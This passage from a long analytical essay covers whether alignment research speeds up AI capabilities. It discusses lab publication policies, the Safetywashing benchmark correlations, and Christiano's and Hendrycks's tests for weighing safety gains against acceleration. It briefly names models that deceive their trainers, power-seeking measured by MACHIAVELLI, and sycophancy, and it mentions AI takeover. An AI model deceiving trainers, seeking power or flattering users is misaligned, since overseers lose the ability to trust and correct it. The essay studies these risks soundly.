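The Charter also has no separate category for training methods that improve both safety and usefulness. Anyone who regarded RLHF as safety research would conclude from the clause that OpenAI should share it, and that sharing it would become more important as AI advanced. Anthropic separates such methods from the study of whether models are aligned, so it could treat them more cautiously, though it never says that it will.

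Eight years later, OpenAI's chief executive listed the company's current principles in *Our principles* (Altman, 2026): democratization, empowerment, universal prosperity, resilience and adaptability. He does not mention publishing research. He does write that OpenAI was nervous about releasing the weights (the numbers that make up a trained network) of GPT-2, its 2019 language model. He calls that worry misplaced in retrospect, which is a rare case of a laboratory naming something it was too cautious about.

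### What the laboratories publish now

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had tightened its rules on publication. The newspaper cited seven current and former DeepMind scientists, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind's new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025) says that DeepMind now holds "strategic" papers on generative AI for six months, and that researchers often have to persuade several staff members that a paper is worth publishing. One researcher couldn't imagine the company publishing the transformer papers today. Those papers described the network design behind nearly all current language models, and Google's competitors built their businesses on it.

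This policy looks like Anthropic's rule for capabilities research, but its reported motive is commercial. The head of Iris.ai, a start-up, complained that it would stifle innovation, which is roughly the effect that someone worried about acceleration would want. ITdaily's *Gemini Above All* adds that DeepMind blocks some papers entirely, including comparisons that make its Gemini models look worse than a competitor's. Nobody would learn how to build a stronger model from such a comparison, so a laboratory concerned only about acceleration would have no reason to block it. Under Anthropic's categories, it would be closer to alignment science than to capabilities, if it fitted anywhere.

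DeepMind started out much more open. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) credits Google and DeepMind together with 969 papers on generative AI, after adjusting for shared authorship, compared with 64 for OpenAI and 62 for Anthropic.

OpenAI publishes few papers, and very few of its employees write them. John Ioannidis, who studies scientific practice at Stanford, looked at 317 private AI companies valued at over a billion dollars. 许 (2026) reported in *超半数AI初创企业从未发表研究论文* that more than half had never led a paper, and that only eight of OpenAI's roughly 4,500 employees had published five or more that met his criteria. OpenAI nevertheless received almost 40% of the citations in his data. Ioannidis didn't count blog posts and technical reports, where AI companies now announce much of their work, so his figures are better evidence of a retreat from journals and conferences than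 of secrecy.

The laboratories still publish most freely on whether models are safe. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) cites a January 2026 post on Anthropic's alignment blog about Petri, the company's open-source tool for auditing models, and the findings of a pilot alignment evaluation that Anthropic and OpenAI ran together. Anthropic releases each model with a system card, a document that assesses the model's capabilities and risks. In 2026 it also began publishing broader risk reports, which it expects to issue every three to six months.

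There are exceptions here too. OpenAI declined to publish a safety report for GPT-4.1 in 2025, arguing that it wasn't a frontier model. Fortune's *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of breach of trust* (2025) describes a dispute over Google's late report on Gemini 2.5 Pro. In October 2026, Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought strict control over what outside evaluators could publish. *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026) attributes this to fear for trade secrets. Anthropic responded that evaluators it had worked with before choose what to publish, but that it keeps a right to review and approve reports by new ones. OpenAI said that it removes confidential details but doesn't ask to approve whole reports.

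AI developers share some evidence with only a few outsiders. METR found that Anthropic's risk report relied substantially on non-public material, including internal tests of how well Anthropic's models do AI research. METR received answers to more than two dozen questions about the report and stated where non-public evidence had influenced its conclusions. The 2023 categories don't cover such tests well, because the tests measure what a model can do without improving it or establishing whether it is aligned. Publishing the tests might still help a competitor, who could train models to do well on them.

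The evidence is thinnest for alignment capabilities, the category for which a rule would matter most. Outsiders can't tell, for instance, whether OpenAI trained o1 with the process supervision it had published, an improved version or something else. A laboratory might keep a better alignment technique private because publishing it could both speed up the field and help a competitor. *On closed-door AI safety research* lists the risk of helping a competitor as a reason why safety research with uses in capabilities might stay unpublished. The lack of a publication doesn't show which motive applied. Cases where the two motives would lead to different decisions, such as DeepMind's unflattering comparisons, suggest that commercial interest explains a good part of what the laboratories withhold.

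Decisions about releasing models have moved furthest from the 2023 reasoning. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reports that in November 2026 Anthropic postponed its newest frontier model by six weeks to strengthen safeguards against unauthorised hacking. Amodei, its chief executive, said the delay could grow if progress on safety and security was unsatisfactory by January. With the first Claude, Anthropic had considered how far the model was ahead of the public state of the art. Now the length of the delay depends on whether the safeguards are ready, which a competitor's launch would not change. The US government is now involved too. *Labs told NSA they could plausibly break encryption with more compute* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Axios described the National Security Agency's oversight of unreleased models as working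 like "a secret regulatory regime", and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several of them.

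## Measuring safety and capability effects together

The size of a project's side effects is hard to judge from its category. Hendrycks and Mazeika wanted researchers to measure them. The researcher first measures how much a method improves its safety metric, such as a score for detecting anomalies. The researcher then checks whether the method can also raise general capabilities by measuring its effect on scores that tend to rise with them, such as accuracy on ImageNet or reward in Atari games. Hendrycks and Mazeika wanted papers to report both results.

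The second step relies on correlates because nobody can measure general capability directly. ImageNet accuracy is a reasonable stand-in for general vision capability, since models that classify its photographs well also tend to do well on other visual tasks. But it can miss gains in efficiency. Suppose a new training method reaches the same accuracy with half the compute. A researcher who compares only the finished models will find no change in capability, even though anyone could use the saved compute to train a larger model.

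### Movement along the trend and away from it

Hendrycks and Mazeika illustrate the idea with three models. A researcher starts with model A and wants a better safety score. Models B and C both have one, but B has the same general capabilities as A, while C is more capable all round. Hendrycks and Mazeika prefer B because, although a smarter system makes fewer careless mistakes, it can also do more damage if somebody misuses it or if it has the wrong goals.

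They then plot anomaly detection performance against ImageNet accuracy for real classifiers. Ordinary classifiers with higher accuracy also tend to detect anomalies better. A successful safety method makes a classifier better at detecting anomalies than ordinary classifiers with the same accuracy.

The usual detection score is the chance that a detector rates a random anomaly as more anomalous than a random ordinary image, so guessing gives 50% and a perfect detector gets 100%. If the trend between ImageNet accuracy and detection continued to perfect accuracy, the detection score would reach only about 88%. Better classifiers alone therefore wouldn't solve anomaly detection, which leaves work for safety researchers.

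Suppose again that ordinary models gain half a point on the safety metric for each extra point of accuracy. If a method raises accuracy by 2 points and the safety metric by 3, the accuracy gain accounts for 1 of the 3 safety points, and the other 2 are differential progress.

### The ratio and the stricter rule

Hendrycks and Mazeika offer two standards for judging these numbers. The looser one is to improve the balance between safety and capabilities, which they also call a safety-capabilities ratio. The invented method meets this standard because it gains 1.5 safety points per point of accuracy, three times what the trend predicts. It fails the stricter standard, the minimal-externalities rule, because accuracy rose by 2 points, and a bigger safety gain would not change that.

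The ratio is best read as a comparison with the trend, because ranking methods by its exact value is misleading when the capability effect is close to zero. A method that adds 0.1 points of safety and nothing to accuracy would have an infinite ratio, and would rank above one that adds 10 points of safety and 1 point of accuracy. Christiano would avoid this by subtracting the harm of acceleration from the safety gain instead of dividing the gain by it.

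Hendrycks agrees that the ratio is what ultimately matters, but thinks researchers should act on the stricter rule. He borrows a distinction from ethics between a criterion of rightness, which defines what makes an action right, and a decision procedure, which people follow when they choose. The two can differ because people make mistakes when they apply the criterion directly. Drivers should avoid hurting anyone, for example, but they do this better by obeying the speed limit than by working out a safe speed for themselves, because they would often overrate their own skill.

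Hendrycks expects mistakes in AI research to favour capabilities, because uncertainty about a project's effects, competition, and the rewards for building superhuman models all push in that direction. Researchers who want to pursue a project can usually persuade themselves that its safety benefits are large enough. He also thinks a growing field needs an explicit goal that many people can follow, and that avoiding capabilities externalities is a better goal than pursuing capabilities in the hope that they will reduce risk later. He acknowledges that he may just be particularly risk-averse.

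Measurement leaves less room for motivated reasoning, but the researcher still chooses which ordinary models define the trend. If a different selection gave 1.5 safety points per point of accuracy, the trend would account for all 3 points of the gain in the invented example, and the method would fail even the looser standard. The strict rule avoids this problem because it doesn't need a trend.

However, the strict rule gives no figure for an acceptable effect. Hendrycks and Mazeika say only that the improvement should be approximately independent of general capabilities. If repeated training runs of the same model differ by 0.3 points of accuracy, a small experiment can't distinguish a gain of 0.2 points from no gain, and the researcher can honestly report finding no effect. Less careful experiments would therefore pass more easily, so researchers would have to report the smallest effect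 they could have detected as well as the effect they found.

Some researchers object that they must advance capabilities to study long-term safety problems, which is one of Anthropic's reasons for building frontier models. Hendrycks and Mazeika reply that many important and neglected problems don't require this, and that safety researchers can wait for others to advance capabilities and use the results. Their reply seems right for a university group, which has plenty to study in existing models. It is less convincing if the worst problems appear only in the most capable models, because researchers outside the leading companies may then study those problems late or not at all.

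### Questions for a researcher to answer

Hendrycks and Mazeika also wrote the X-Risk Sheet, a questionnaire that researchers fill in about their own papers. ("X-risk" is short for existential risk, one that could permanently curtail humanity's potential.) Six of its fifteen questions concern the balance between safety and capabilities. Two of these six require a written answer. In one, the researcher explains how the work improves safety more than capabilities, and in the other, the researcher plays devil's advocate and names a way the work could hasten general capabilities or catastrophe.

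The remaining four are boxes to tick:

- whether the work advances tasks that capabilities researchers usually study
- whether it helps with any of a long list of general goals, including prediction, efficiency, reasoning, planning, helpfulness and following clear instructions
- whether general cognitive ability or education strongly predicts how well humans do at the skill
- whether the safety gain comes along with, or as a result of, advances in other capabilities

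A tick counts as evidence of an externality, but no single answer decides the matter.

One completed example covers Jiminy Cricket, a set of 25 text adventure games in which the researchers labelled actions as moral or immoral. To finish their experiments in reasonable time, they modified a popular software library so that the language model GPT-2 produced text faster. They acknowledge on the sheet that this contributes to capabilities research, but leave the box for general goals empty because other tools already gave similar speed-ups.

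That answer is defensible, but a stricter judge would have ticked the box, since efficiency is on the list. Hendrycks and Mazeika also helped create Jiminy Cricket, so they were assessing their own work. If Hendrycks is right about motivated reasoning, someone else should fill in the sheet, or at least check it.

### Which safety benchmarks follow capability

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) replaced some of this judgement with data in *Safetywashing*. They studied which safety benchmarks make it easy to present improvements in capability as progress on safety, a practice they call "safetywashing".

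They first needed a single measure of capability. They collected the results of 26 chat models on 12 benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and language, and put them in a table with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark. They rescaled every column to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, so that no benchmark counted for more just because its scores were more spread out. Then they used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combination of columns on which the models differ most. A model's capabilities score is that weighted sum:

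score of model *i* = *w*₁*B*ᵢ₁ + *w*₂*B*ᵢ₂ + … + *w*₁₂*B*ᵢ₁₂

Here *B*ᵢ₁ is model *i*'s rescaled result on the first benchmark and *w*₁ is that benchmark's weight. This single score accounts for about 71% of the variation among the chat models. In a separate analysis of 27 base models, which are pretrained but not tuned for conversation, the figure was about 78%. The chat models' scores spanned at least the range from −7.56, for a very small Qwen model, to 4.85, for Mixtral 8x22B.

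Next they ran the same chat models on safety benchmarks, scored so that higher always meant safer, and calculated the Spearman correlation with the capabilities score. This correlation is 100% if the two rankings are identical, −100% if one reverses the other, and around zero if they are unrelated. The formula for *n* models without ties is 1 − 6Σ*d*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1)), where *d* is the difference between a model's two ranks. If four models ranked 1, 2, 3, 4 on capability and 1, 3, 2, 4 on safety, the squared differences would add up to 2, and the correlation would be 1 − 12/60, or 80%.

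To interpret the results, Ren and colleagues note that two capabilities benchmarks correlate at 67.5% on average, and they call any correlation below 40% low. The 67.5% figure is a slightly lenient standard, because individual tests generally correlate more strongly with a combined score than with each other. When one component explains 71% of the variance, a typical capabilities benchmark should correlate with it at about the square root of 0.71, or 84%. Several safety benchmarks come close to or exceed 84%.

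| Area | Benchmark | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| Human preferences | MT-Bench | 78.7% |
| Human preferences | Chatbot Arena | 62.1% |
| Moral knowledge | ETHICS | 82.2% |
| Moral behaviour in games | MACHIAVELLI | −49.9% |
| Not just agreeing with the user | Sycophancy | −66.8% |
| Bias | BBQ, ambiguous questions | −37.3% |
| Bias | CrowS-Pairs | 28.5% |
| Bias | Discrim-Eval | 33.2% |
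| Avoiding common misconceptions | TruthfulQA | 81.2% |
| Supervising stronger models | GPQA | 77.7% |
| Supervising stronger models | QuALITY | 88.8% |
| Lacking knowledge useful for weapons | WMDP, three subjects | −81.1% to −87.5% |

Around half of the safety benchmarks in the study correlated highly with capability. Among robustness benchmarks, the older fixed tests correlated with capability, but newer attacks on chatbots did not. Correlations with training compute were mostly similar, so a company could improve many of its safety scores just by training a larger model.

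Tests of human preference largely measure competence, which is unsurprising because people prefer competent answers. Stronger models can recognise the everyday moral considerations tested by ETHICS, but they behaved somewhat worse on MACHIAVELLI, which records whether a model seeks power or does harm while playing a game. The likely explanation is that knowing what is right differs from doing it, but Ren and colleagues warn against relying on even this distinction without measuring.

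Whether a safety measure tracks general capabilities sometimes depends on how researchers score the same ability. For example, the Brier score, a common measure of calibration, is roughly the sum of a calibration error and a second term that shrinks as the model becomes more accurate. If one model is 90% confident and right 90% of the time, and another is 60% confident and right 60% of the time, both are perfectly calibrated. But the second term is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 for the first model and 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 for the second, so the more accurate model gets the better (lower) score. Across chat models, the Brier score had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge. A measure that keeps only the calibration error had a 20.1% correlation.

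The Brier score can still be useful for comparing calibration methods on a single model, where accuracy doesn't vary much. But Ren and colleagues doubt that people will keep to such conventions once a benchmark becomes popular. The bias test BBQ, for example, has two sets of questions. In the first, the passage doesn't contain the answer, so an unbiased model should decline to guess. The second, where the passage does contain the answer, mostly tests reading comprehension, and its scores correlate with capability at 76.8%. BBQ's creators presented the second set as a comparison for the first, yet Google DeepMind has reported it as a safety result.

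### Two directions of influence

These correlations show whether more capable models get better safety scores. A capability externality is the reverse effect, in which safety work makes models more capable. Hendrycks treats the two effects separately in a survey of open safety problems, which describes how general progress affects each research area and, in another entry, what externalities the area has. On moral decision-making, he says that models that understand the world better will also understand morality better. He thinks researchers can still avoid most externalities by using the knowledge models already have instead of improving their understanding of the world.

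The 82.2% for ETHICS suggests that future models will do better on it without help from safety researchers. That is a good reason to work on something else, as Ren and colleagues also argue. The figure doesn't show that training a model on moral questions would make it better at mathematics.

A low correlation between a benchmark and capability doesn't show that a method has little effect on capability either. A team might reduce sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear, with an algorithm that makes all kinds of training more efficient. The algorithm would have a large externality even though the sycophancy benchmark correlates negatively with capability. Detecting that externality requires measuring the method itself, as Hendrycks and Mazeika proposed.

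The distinction also matters for their own advice to limit externalities by training models on lasting human values instead of preferences about everyday tasks. Scores on ETHICS, a test of knowledge of such values that Hendrycks helped create, correlated with capability slightly more than scores on MT-Bench, a benchmark of task preferences. The advice may still be right, since the study didn't measure externalities. But anyone who treats a high correlation as proof of an externality would have to reject both benchmarks.

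Ren and colleagues left out anomaly detection, the leading example from 2022, because it lacked a well-established benchmark of the kind they needed. They also accept that the correlations may change with new models and training methods, and recommend checking them regularly. TruthfulQA scores, for instance, seemed to follow scale less closely when models were weaker. A judge could have measured the correlation properly in 2021 and concluded that TruthfulQA was largely separate from capability, but would have reached the opposite conclusion in 2024.

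### A threshold for funding

In *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race*, Kapelko (June 2026) proposed using the correlation to decide which projects get money. A Pigouvian tax charges people for the harm their activity does to others, as when a factory pays for its pollution. Kapelko imagines an organisation that helps competing AI laboratories share computing, data and some research. It would charge a fee for each deal, set to match the extra danger from the faster progress the deal causes, and spend the proceeds on alignment research. Laboratories would join voluntarily because the organisation would save them the trouble of finding and checking partners.

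If the alignment research also advances capabilities, the fund speeds up the race it is supposed to make safer. Kapelko would therefore pay only for projects whose measured correlation with the capabilities component, written ρ, is below a published threshold. In the model, a share 1 − ρ of the money increases the rate at which people learn to make AI safe, and the remaining share ρ makes capabilities grow faster. The fund succeeds if safety reaches the necessary level before the leading laboratory's system becomes valuable enough that competition makes the laboratory deploy it. This is possible only if ρ is below a critical value:

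ρ_crit = τΓα / (τΓα + *L*κ)

Here τ is the time spent on safety research before deployment, Γ is the distance the leading laboratory still has to go, and *L* is the amount of safety learning still needed. The fund turns money into safety learning with efficiency α, and κ is how strongly the leaked money speeds up capabilities. The limit is looser when deployment is far away and tighter when there is a lot left to learn.

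With invented values of 3 for τΓα and 1 for *L*κ, the critical value of ρ is 3/4. The money the fund needs is proportional to 1/(3 − 4ρ), so a portfolio with ρ at 0.5 needs three times as much as one with no leakage, and a portfolio at 0.7 needs fifteen times as much. At 0.75 or above, no amount is enough. Kapelko also considers a more exact version, in which safety learning builds up gradually. In that version, if any money leaks, a large enough fund is self-defeating even below the threshold, because the leak grows in proportion to the fund and the time saved on safety doesn't.

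The algebra supports the sensible warning that more alignment funding won't help if too much of it advances capabilities. But the proposal uses ρ both for the correlation between rankings of models in Ren and colleagues' study and for the share of money that advances capabilities in the funding model. A correlation of 30% doesn't mean that 30% of the money advances capabilities. Nor could a share of money be negative, as the correlation for sycophancy is.

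A single project has no correlation until someone chooses a benchmark to represent it. Applicants would naturally choose a benchmark with a low correlation, so the sycophancy project with the efficient algorithm would get funded. Ren and colleagues already list grant applications among the causes of safetywashing.

Kapelko admits that there is no agreed way to measure the differential value of interpretability research, and that some projects will always have a correlation with capabilities above zero. The reply is that funders today don't measure correlations at all, so even a weak filter would at worst reproduce the present distribution of money. But the result could be worse than that, because a misleading number could move money from projects that experienced funders would have chosen to projects that only look unrelated to capabilities. The fund could reduce this problem by paying for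 a small pilot, measuring the method's effects on both safety and capability, and releasing the rest of the money only if the pilot passes.

### What counts as a capability

All these measurements depend on people agreeing about what a capability is. Christiano and Hendrycks argued about this after the release of ChatGPT. Hendrycks had said that most research on adversarial robustness, which makes models harder to trick, has no side effects on general capabilities, and that honesty research so far had none either. Christiano disagreed, arguing that unreliability keeps companies from using machine learning in many applications, so robustness research that works in practice makes products more valuable. He disagreed even more strongly about honesty, because systems that confidently say false things are hard for a company like Google to deploy.

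Hendrycks replied that he doesn't equate general capabilities with commercial value, and pointed to abilities like those on the X-Risk Sheet's list of goals. He also meant only honesty, not truthfulness, which also requires accuracy. A lie detector for models could make them more honest without teaching them any new facts. He accepts that safer systems are more likely to be deployed and that this could make dangers arrive sooner, but considers the effect very small compared with that of working on capabilities directly. Anyone who counted every such effect would also have to stop discussing the dangers of AI in public, since that attracts investment too.

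Christiano complained that people were using "capabilities" to mean anything that makes AI more valuable in the short term. So he and Hendrycks are closer on the word's meaning than they seem, but they disagree about which effects matter enough to count. Hendrycks's definition is better for a test because a researcher can measure reasoning or image recognition before publishing but can't measure future sales.

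Some of the acceleration he worries about comes through sales. His main example of a harmful externality was that OpenAI's alignment team, through InstructGPT, helped ChatGPT arrive much earlier, which made Google more competitive and brought billions into AI. Part of this effect may have come from abilities on his list, such as following instructions, but investors also saw a product that people wanted. The measured-differential test therefore needs a separate estimate of commercial effects.

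### Deciding what to start

A researcher choosing a project has no method to measure yet, so the best substitute is the record of similar methods. Hendrycks uses this record to assess whole research areas. He thinks research on trojans (hidden behaviours that a secret trigger sets off) is unlikely to affect general capabilities, because the attacks are so specialised and the defences mainly matter for safety. He is more cautious about lie detection, because a good detector might uncover knowledge that a model has but doesn't use, and so help people get more advanced work out of it.

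This kind of forecast is less reliable the less the new project resembles the old ones. Ren and colleagues found that plausible arguments were poor predictors of which benchmarks would correlate with capability, and such arguments may also be poor predictors of which methods will improve it. A team can apply Ren and colleagues' measure before developing anything, by running existing models on a proposed benchmark. The results would indicate whether larger models are likely to solve the problem anyway, but would reveal little about side effects, for the reasons above.

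Sometimes a project's design rules out a direct effect on capabilities. Hendrycks points out that much work on calibration and anomaly detection uses a finished model without changing it. For example, a classifier gives each possible answer a raw score and then converts the scores into probabilities. Dividing all the raw scores by the same positive number changes how confident the classifier is, but the highest score remains the highest, so the researcher can know before running any experiment that the classifier's answers and accuracy will stay the same.

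RLHF, constitutional AI and process supervision have no such guarantee, so a team would have to rely on a pilot that resembles the eventual use. A team working with small models on simple tasks may be unable to run one.

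## Weighing safety gains against acceleration

Christiano, who led much of the early work on RLHF at OpenAI, thinks researchers should accept some acceleration if they get enough safety in return. In his exchange with Hendrycks he proposed taking a project's safety progress and subtracting X times the amount by which the project brings powerful AI forward:

net benefit = safety progress − *X* × acceleration

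X is the amount of safety progress needed to make up for one unit of acceleration. A project passes the net-benefit test if the safety progress it produces is greater than X times the acceleration it causes.

Christiano's example compares two projects. Project A produces 1 unit of safety and no capability, while project B produces 10 units of safety and 1 of capability. He defines the units so that a unit of safety and a unit of capability take similar labour to discover, and he considers B better. Ranking projects by their ratio of safety to capability puts A first, because its ratio is infinite and B's is 10. The net-benefit test subtracts X units of safety for each unit of capability, so A scores 1 and B scores 10 − X. B scores higher than A if X is below 9. If X is between 9 and 10, B still does more good than harm, but less net good than A. If X is above 10, B does more harm than good.

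The ratio still works for judging B on its own, because B's ratio of 10 is greater than X exactly when its net benefit is positive. The two rules give different answers when projects compete for the same people or money, because a ratio doesn't reflect a project's size. A funder who can afford both projects should fund both if X is below 10.

Christiano's test is more permissive than the minimal-externalities rule, but doesn't approve all work done for safety. He is fairly sympathetic to the view that laboratories shouldn't build bigger models sooner to study safety problems sooner, and finds OpenAI's and Anthropic's arguments for doing so unpersuasive. Building them sooner causes more acceleration because improving capabilities is the whole plan, and much of the safety work could wait until such models would have existed anyway. He calls this his best guess on a complicated question.

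### How much safety work speeds things up

Christiano thought the dispute should be about quantities, and complained that he hadn't seen reasonable rough calculations from people who worried about safety research's side effects. He estimated that if 10% of AI researchers worked on safety and ignored side effects, they would speed up overall progress by less than 1%. He reasoned that adding 10% more capabilities researchers would speed it up by only about 3%, because researchers duplicate each other's efforts and progress also depends on computing power. Safety researchers would contribute less than that, since they aren't trying to speed anything up. He describes this as a rough argument that the facts of a particular case could overturn.

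He also made what he called a wild guess about how much he had accelerated AI. He thought his work on RLHF and early language models at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020 probably put him among the 100 people who did most to accelerate it, but not among the top 10. He guessed that he sped up progress by a few tenths of a percent over that period and brought powerful AI forward by a few days. The two figures are consistent, since 0.3% of four years is a little over four days.

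The estimate of less than 1% covers only by-products of alignment research. Christiano believes that when safety-minded people did accelerate AI, they did it almost entirely by scaling up models sooner than others would have, especially with GPT-3, which they expected to be a big capabilities advance. Other forum members would also count the founding of laboratories. They point out that OpenAI and Anthropic account for a huge share of the past decade's progress and have close ties to safety researchers. Christiano's narrower figure is the relevant one for someone choosing between two experiments. A funder deciding whether to train new safety researchers should probably use the broader count, since some of those people may go on to start companies.

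The sharpest disagreement about numbers concerned ChatGPT. In early 2023, Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, guessed that ChatGPT was equivalent to about $10 billion of added investment in AI capabilities. When Christiano called this unreasonable, Habryka explained his estimate. He put total AI investment for 2023 at $200–500 billion, including large companies' internal spending. He thought investment could vary by about half of that from year to year, and that about half of the variation, or $50–125 billion, depended on how well products did. ChatGPT would have to account for 8–20% of that amount to be worth $10 billion, which seemed right to him for the most successful AI product yet.

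Christiano had objected that if people credited every important event so generously, the effects would add up to far more than the total variation. He then corrected himself in Habryka's favour, noting that when causes are independent, their squared effects add up, not the effects themselves. A hundred independent causes that each move investment by $10 billion up or down produce a typical total swing of only $100 billion, because 100 × 10² = 100². Many events can therefore each have a $10 billion effect without double counting.

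Once he saw how broadly Habryka was defining investment, Christiano accepted the $10 billion as an increase of 2–5%. He thought such an increase might bring advanced AI forward by one or two weeks, or by less than a week if it lasted only a year. The second estimate is plausible because, if progress rose in proportion to spending, 2–5% more for one year would gain 1.0–2.6 weeks, and diminishing returns could easily reduce that to less than a week. Allowing for other effects, he guessed that not releasing ChatGPT at all would have delayed advanced AI by one to four weeks.

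Habryka estimated 8–16 weeks. He thought the new money would go more directly into building advanced AI than most AI spending does, and guessed that this made each dollar three to five times as harmful. He also allowed for a small chance that ChatGPT had made the race between Google and Microsoft much worse. So even after agreeing on the amount of money, the two differed several-fold on the number of weeks. Both estimates were for the effect of a product release, and they also disagreed about how much of that effect to attribute to RLHF.

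### Two shortcuts

Researchers usually have to decide before anyone can make even these rough estimates, so they often use shortcuts. One is to assume that capabilities researchers would already be working on a technique if it mattered commercially. Habryka recalled Christiano making this argument about RLHF before ChatGPT, but said he might be misremembering the details.

The inference works only if other researchers have noticed the technique and can predict its value. Christiano himself doubts that the field is so efficient. He thinks it has persistently put too much effort into clever ideas and too little money into larger models. If companies could miss something as simple as scale for years, they could also miss a useful training method.

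The technique may also have little value yet. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) discusses improvements that do little for small models and much more for large ones. In its invented example, a network design makes a small training run 1.1 times as efficient, but a run with 100,000 times as much computation four times as efficient. A company that tried the design on small models would reasonably lose interest. Its lack of interest is therefore evidence about the technique's current value, but the test depends on the technique's value over the years until powerful AI arrives.

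The other shortcut is to argue that somebody will do the work anyway. Christiano said he never doubted that people would eventually adopt RLHF, and that his team just did it before it was commercially important. One critic replied that, if this was true, the work must have made no difference either way. Christiano answered that it matters whether things are done sooner and in a different way. By the critic's reasoning, scaling up language models would also have made no difference, since people would eventually have done it for other reasons. He thinks the main effect of most work in science and engineering is to make things happen sooner.

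This reply is right, but it applies to harms as well as benefits. Suppose that project B's effects would build up evenly over the ten years before powerful AI arrives, and that another team would have done the same work two years later. The project is then responsible for only a fifth of its effects, which is 2 units of safety and 0.2 of acceleration. If X is 5, the net benefit falls from 5 to 1. If X is 12, the net harm falls from 2 to 0.4. The project's net effect is smaller in both cases, but whether it is beneficial or harmful doesn't change.

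Anyone who discounts a project's acceleration because others would have done the work anyway has to discount its safety benefit by the same share, unless the two would have arrived at different times, as they sometimes would. If competitors would have built the profitable part of a method within months but left the safety part for years, the project deserves little blame for the acceleration and a lot of credit for the safety benefit. Christiano makes a similar claim when he says it was good to push people towards a clean, flexible method instead of improvised fixes that gave developers no way to change what they were rewarding. Judging such a claim requires evidence about what competitors would have built, which is hard to get in advance.

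### What a lost week costs

The remaining inputs are the size of the safety gain and the value of X. The safety gain can be measured as the number of weeks of work the project saves the whole safety field, with X = 1 meaning that bringing powerful AI forward by a week loses the field one ordinary week of work. At X = 1, a project that saves six weeks passes if it accelerates AI by one to four weeks, Christiano's range for ChatGPT, and fails if it accelerates AI by 8–16 weeks, Habryka's range.

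Christiano argued that RLHF research benefits safety, but didn't put a number on the gain. He said that more ambitious methods such as debate use the same ingredients as RLHF, and that researchers learn more from building a system and watching it fail than from predicting how it would fail. He accepted that most of these benefits aren't real if the whole approach of training AI on human judgements can't work. The gain should therefore be multiplied by the chance that the approach works. If a project would save 30 weeks of work should the approach succeed, it counts for 6 weeks at a 20% chance of success and 15 weeks at 50%. Informed people can differ by this much because some of the main risks to the approach are unsettled. One is that models will learn to deceive the people training them despite simple countermeasures. Christiano called that a completely open empirical question, and thought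 existing arguments couldn't justify a probability of 90% rather than 50%.

The harm from speeding up AI by a week depends on which week is lost. Christiano didn't think that bringing a ChatGPT-style awakening forward by a week did major harm, partly because so little work on AI risk was going on each week in 2018. If ChatGPT arrives a week early and everything after it happens at the same speed, the lost week comes out of that quiet period, and the busier years that follow are just as long.

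However, new investment speeds up the later years, when many more people are working on safety, with models much closer to the dangerous ones. Christiano expects most of the effective safety work to happen in those conditions, so by his reasoning a week lost then matters far more than one lost earlier. If ChatGPT accelerated AI mainly by attracting money, then counting the lost time as if it were time in 2018 understates the harm.

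Another of his reasons for a low X is that a delay now may lead to faster progress later. If developers avoid making models useful, people will underestimate AI for longer and then rush to catch up when they realise their mistake. He would rather training runs cost $10 billion than $1 billion when transformative AI is near, because that would leave less room for a sudden jump in spending. He thinks such effects would cancel most of the benefit of slowing AI down by avoiding RLHF. This holds only if later progress makes up nearly all of the delay. A delay caused by a shortage of chips or electricity may never be made up, and people could also use the extra time to agree on limits.

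The right value of X depends heavily on what people would do with the time. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that AI companies limit the share of their computing power that goes to capabilities research. They roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay the intelligence explosion, a rapid feedback loop in which AI systems improve AI, by a year. They think that a year alone most likely wouldn't be enough to prevent an AI takeover, and that governments should therefore use it to set up more lasting controls. Someone who expects governments to do that should set X high, much higher than someone who expects them to waste the year. The second person could then approve a project that the first rejects, even if they agree on everything else.

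### The relative-progress problem

Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2023), in *Safeguarding the safeguards*, gave similar advice to governments and charitable foundations that pay for alignment research. Society should want safeguards to advance quickly relative to dangerous capabilities, and a funder makes things worse if its alignment project adds more to the capabilities than to the safeguards. They call this the relative-progress problem and describe four ways it can happen:

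- Alignment makes existing models more useful. Developers earn more to spend on the next model, competitors invest more, and researchers get better AI tools for building AI.
- Alignment researchers discover something that also helps people design more capable models.
- Capabilities researchers describe their work as alignment to get the money, which is likeliest when a large programme defines its subject vaguely.
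- Warnings about powerful AI make people want to build it. Concern about AI risk was part of the reason for founding OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic.

Guest and colleagues thought the incidental discoveries might make little extra difference, since so many people are already looking for capability improvements on purpose. They thought warnings might also make little extra difference, because the public was already paying attention to AI's power.

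They express the goal as a ratio for society as a whole, which can favour the same project as Christiano's subtraction. Suppose safeguards and capabilities both stand at 100 units. Project A adds 1 unit of safeguards and raises the ratio from 1 to 101/100, or 1.01. Project B adds 10 units of safeguards and 1 of capabilities and raises it to 110/101, or about 1.09. B improves the balance more, even though A's own ratio is infinite. With *S* units of safeguards and *C* of capabilities, B raises the ratio more whenever (*S* + 1)/*C* is less than 9, so the existing balance plays the role of Christiano's X.

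Guest and colleagues recommend starting with the projects that reduce large-scale risks most for each gain in usefulness, then moving down the list as the budget grows. Their main reason is that companies already have strong incentives to make AI useful, so a foundation that funds the same work may only replace what a company would have done and add little safety. The "done anyway" argument is sound when funders use it this way to find work that nobody else would do, rather than to excuse the side effects of the work they fund.

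Guest and colleagues also want applicants to explain how their project reduces risk, much as the X-Risk Sheet does, and want critics to look for faults in the explanation. Findings that help both safety and capabilities could be shared only with people working on safeguards, though Guest and colleagues admit that this will often be inappropriate because it hampers scrutiny. They don't offer a value for X or a way to calculate one.

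### Ideas against computing power

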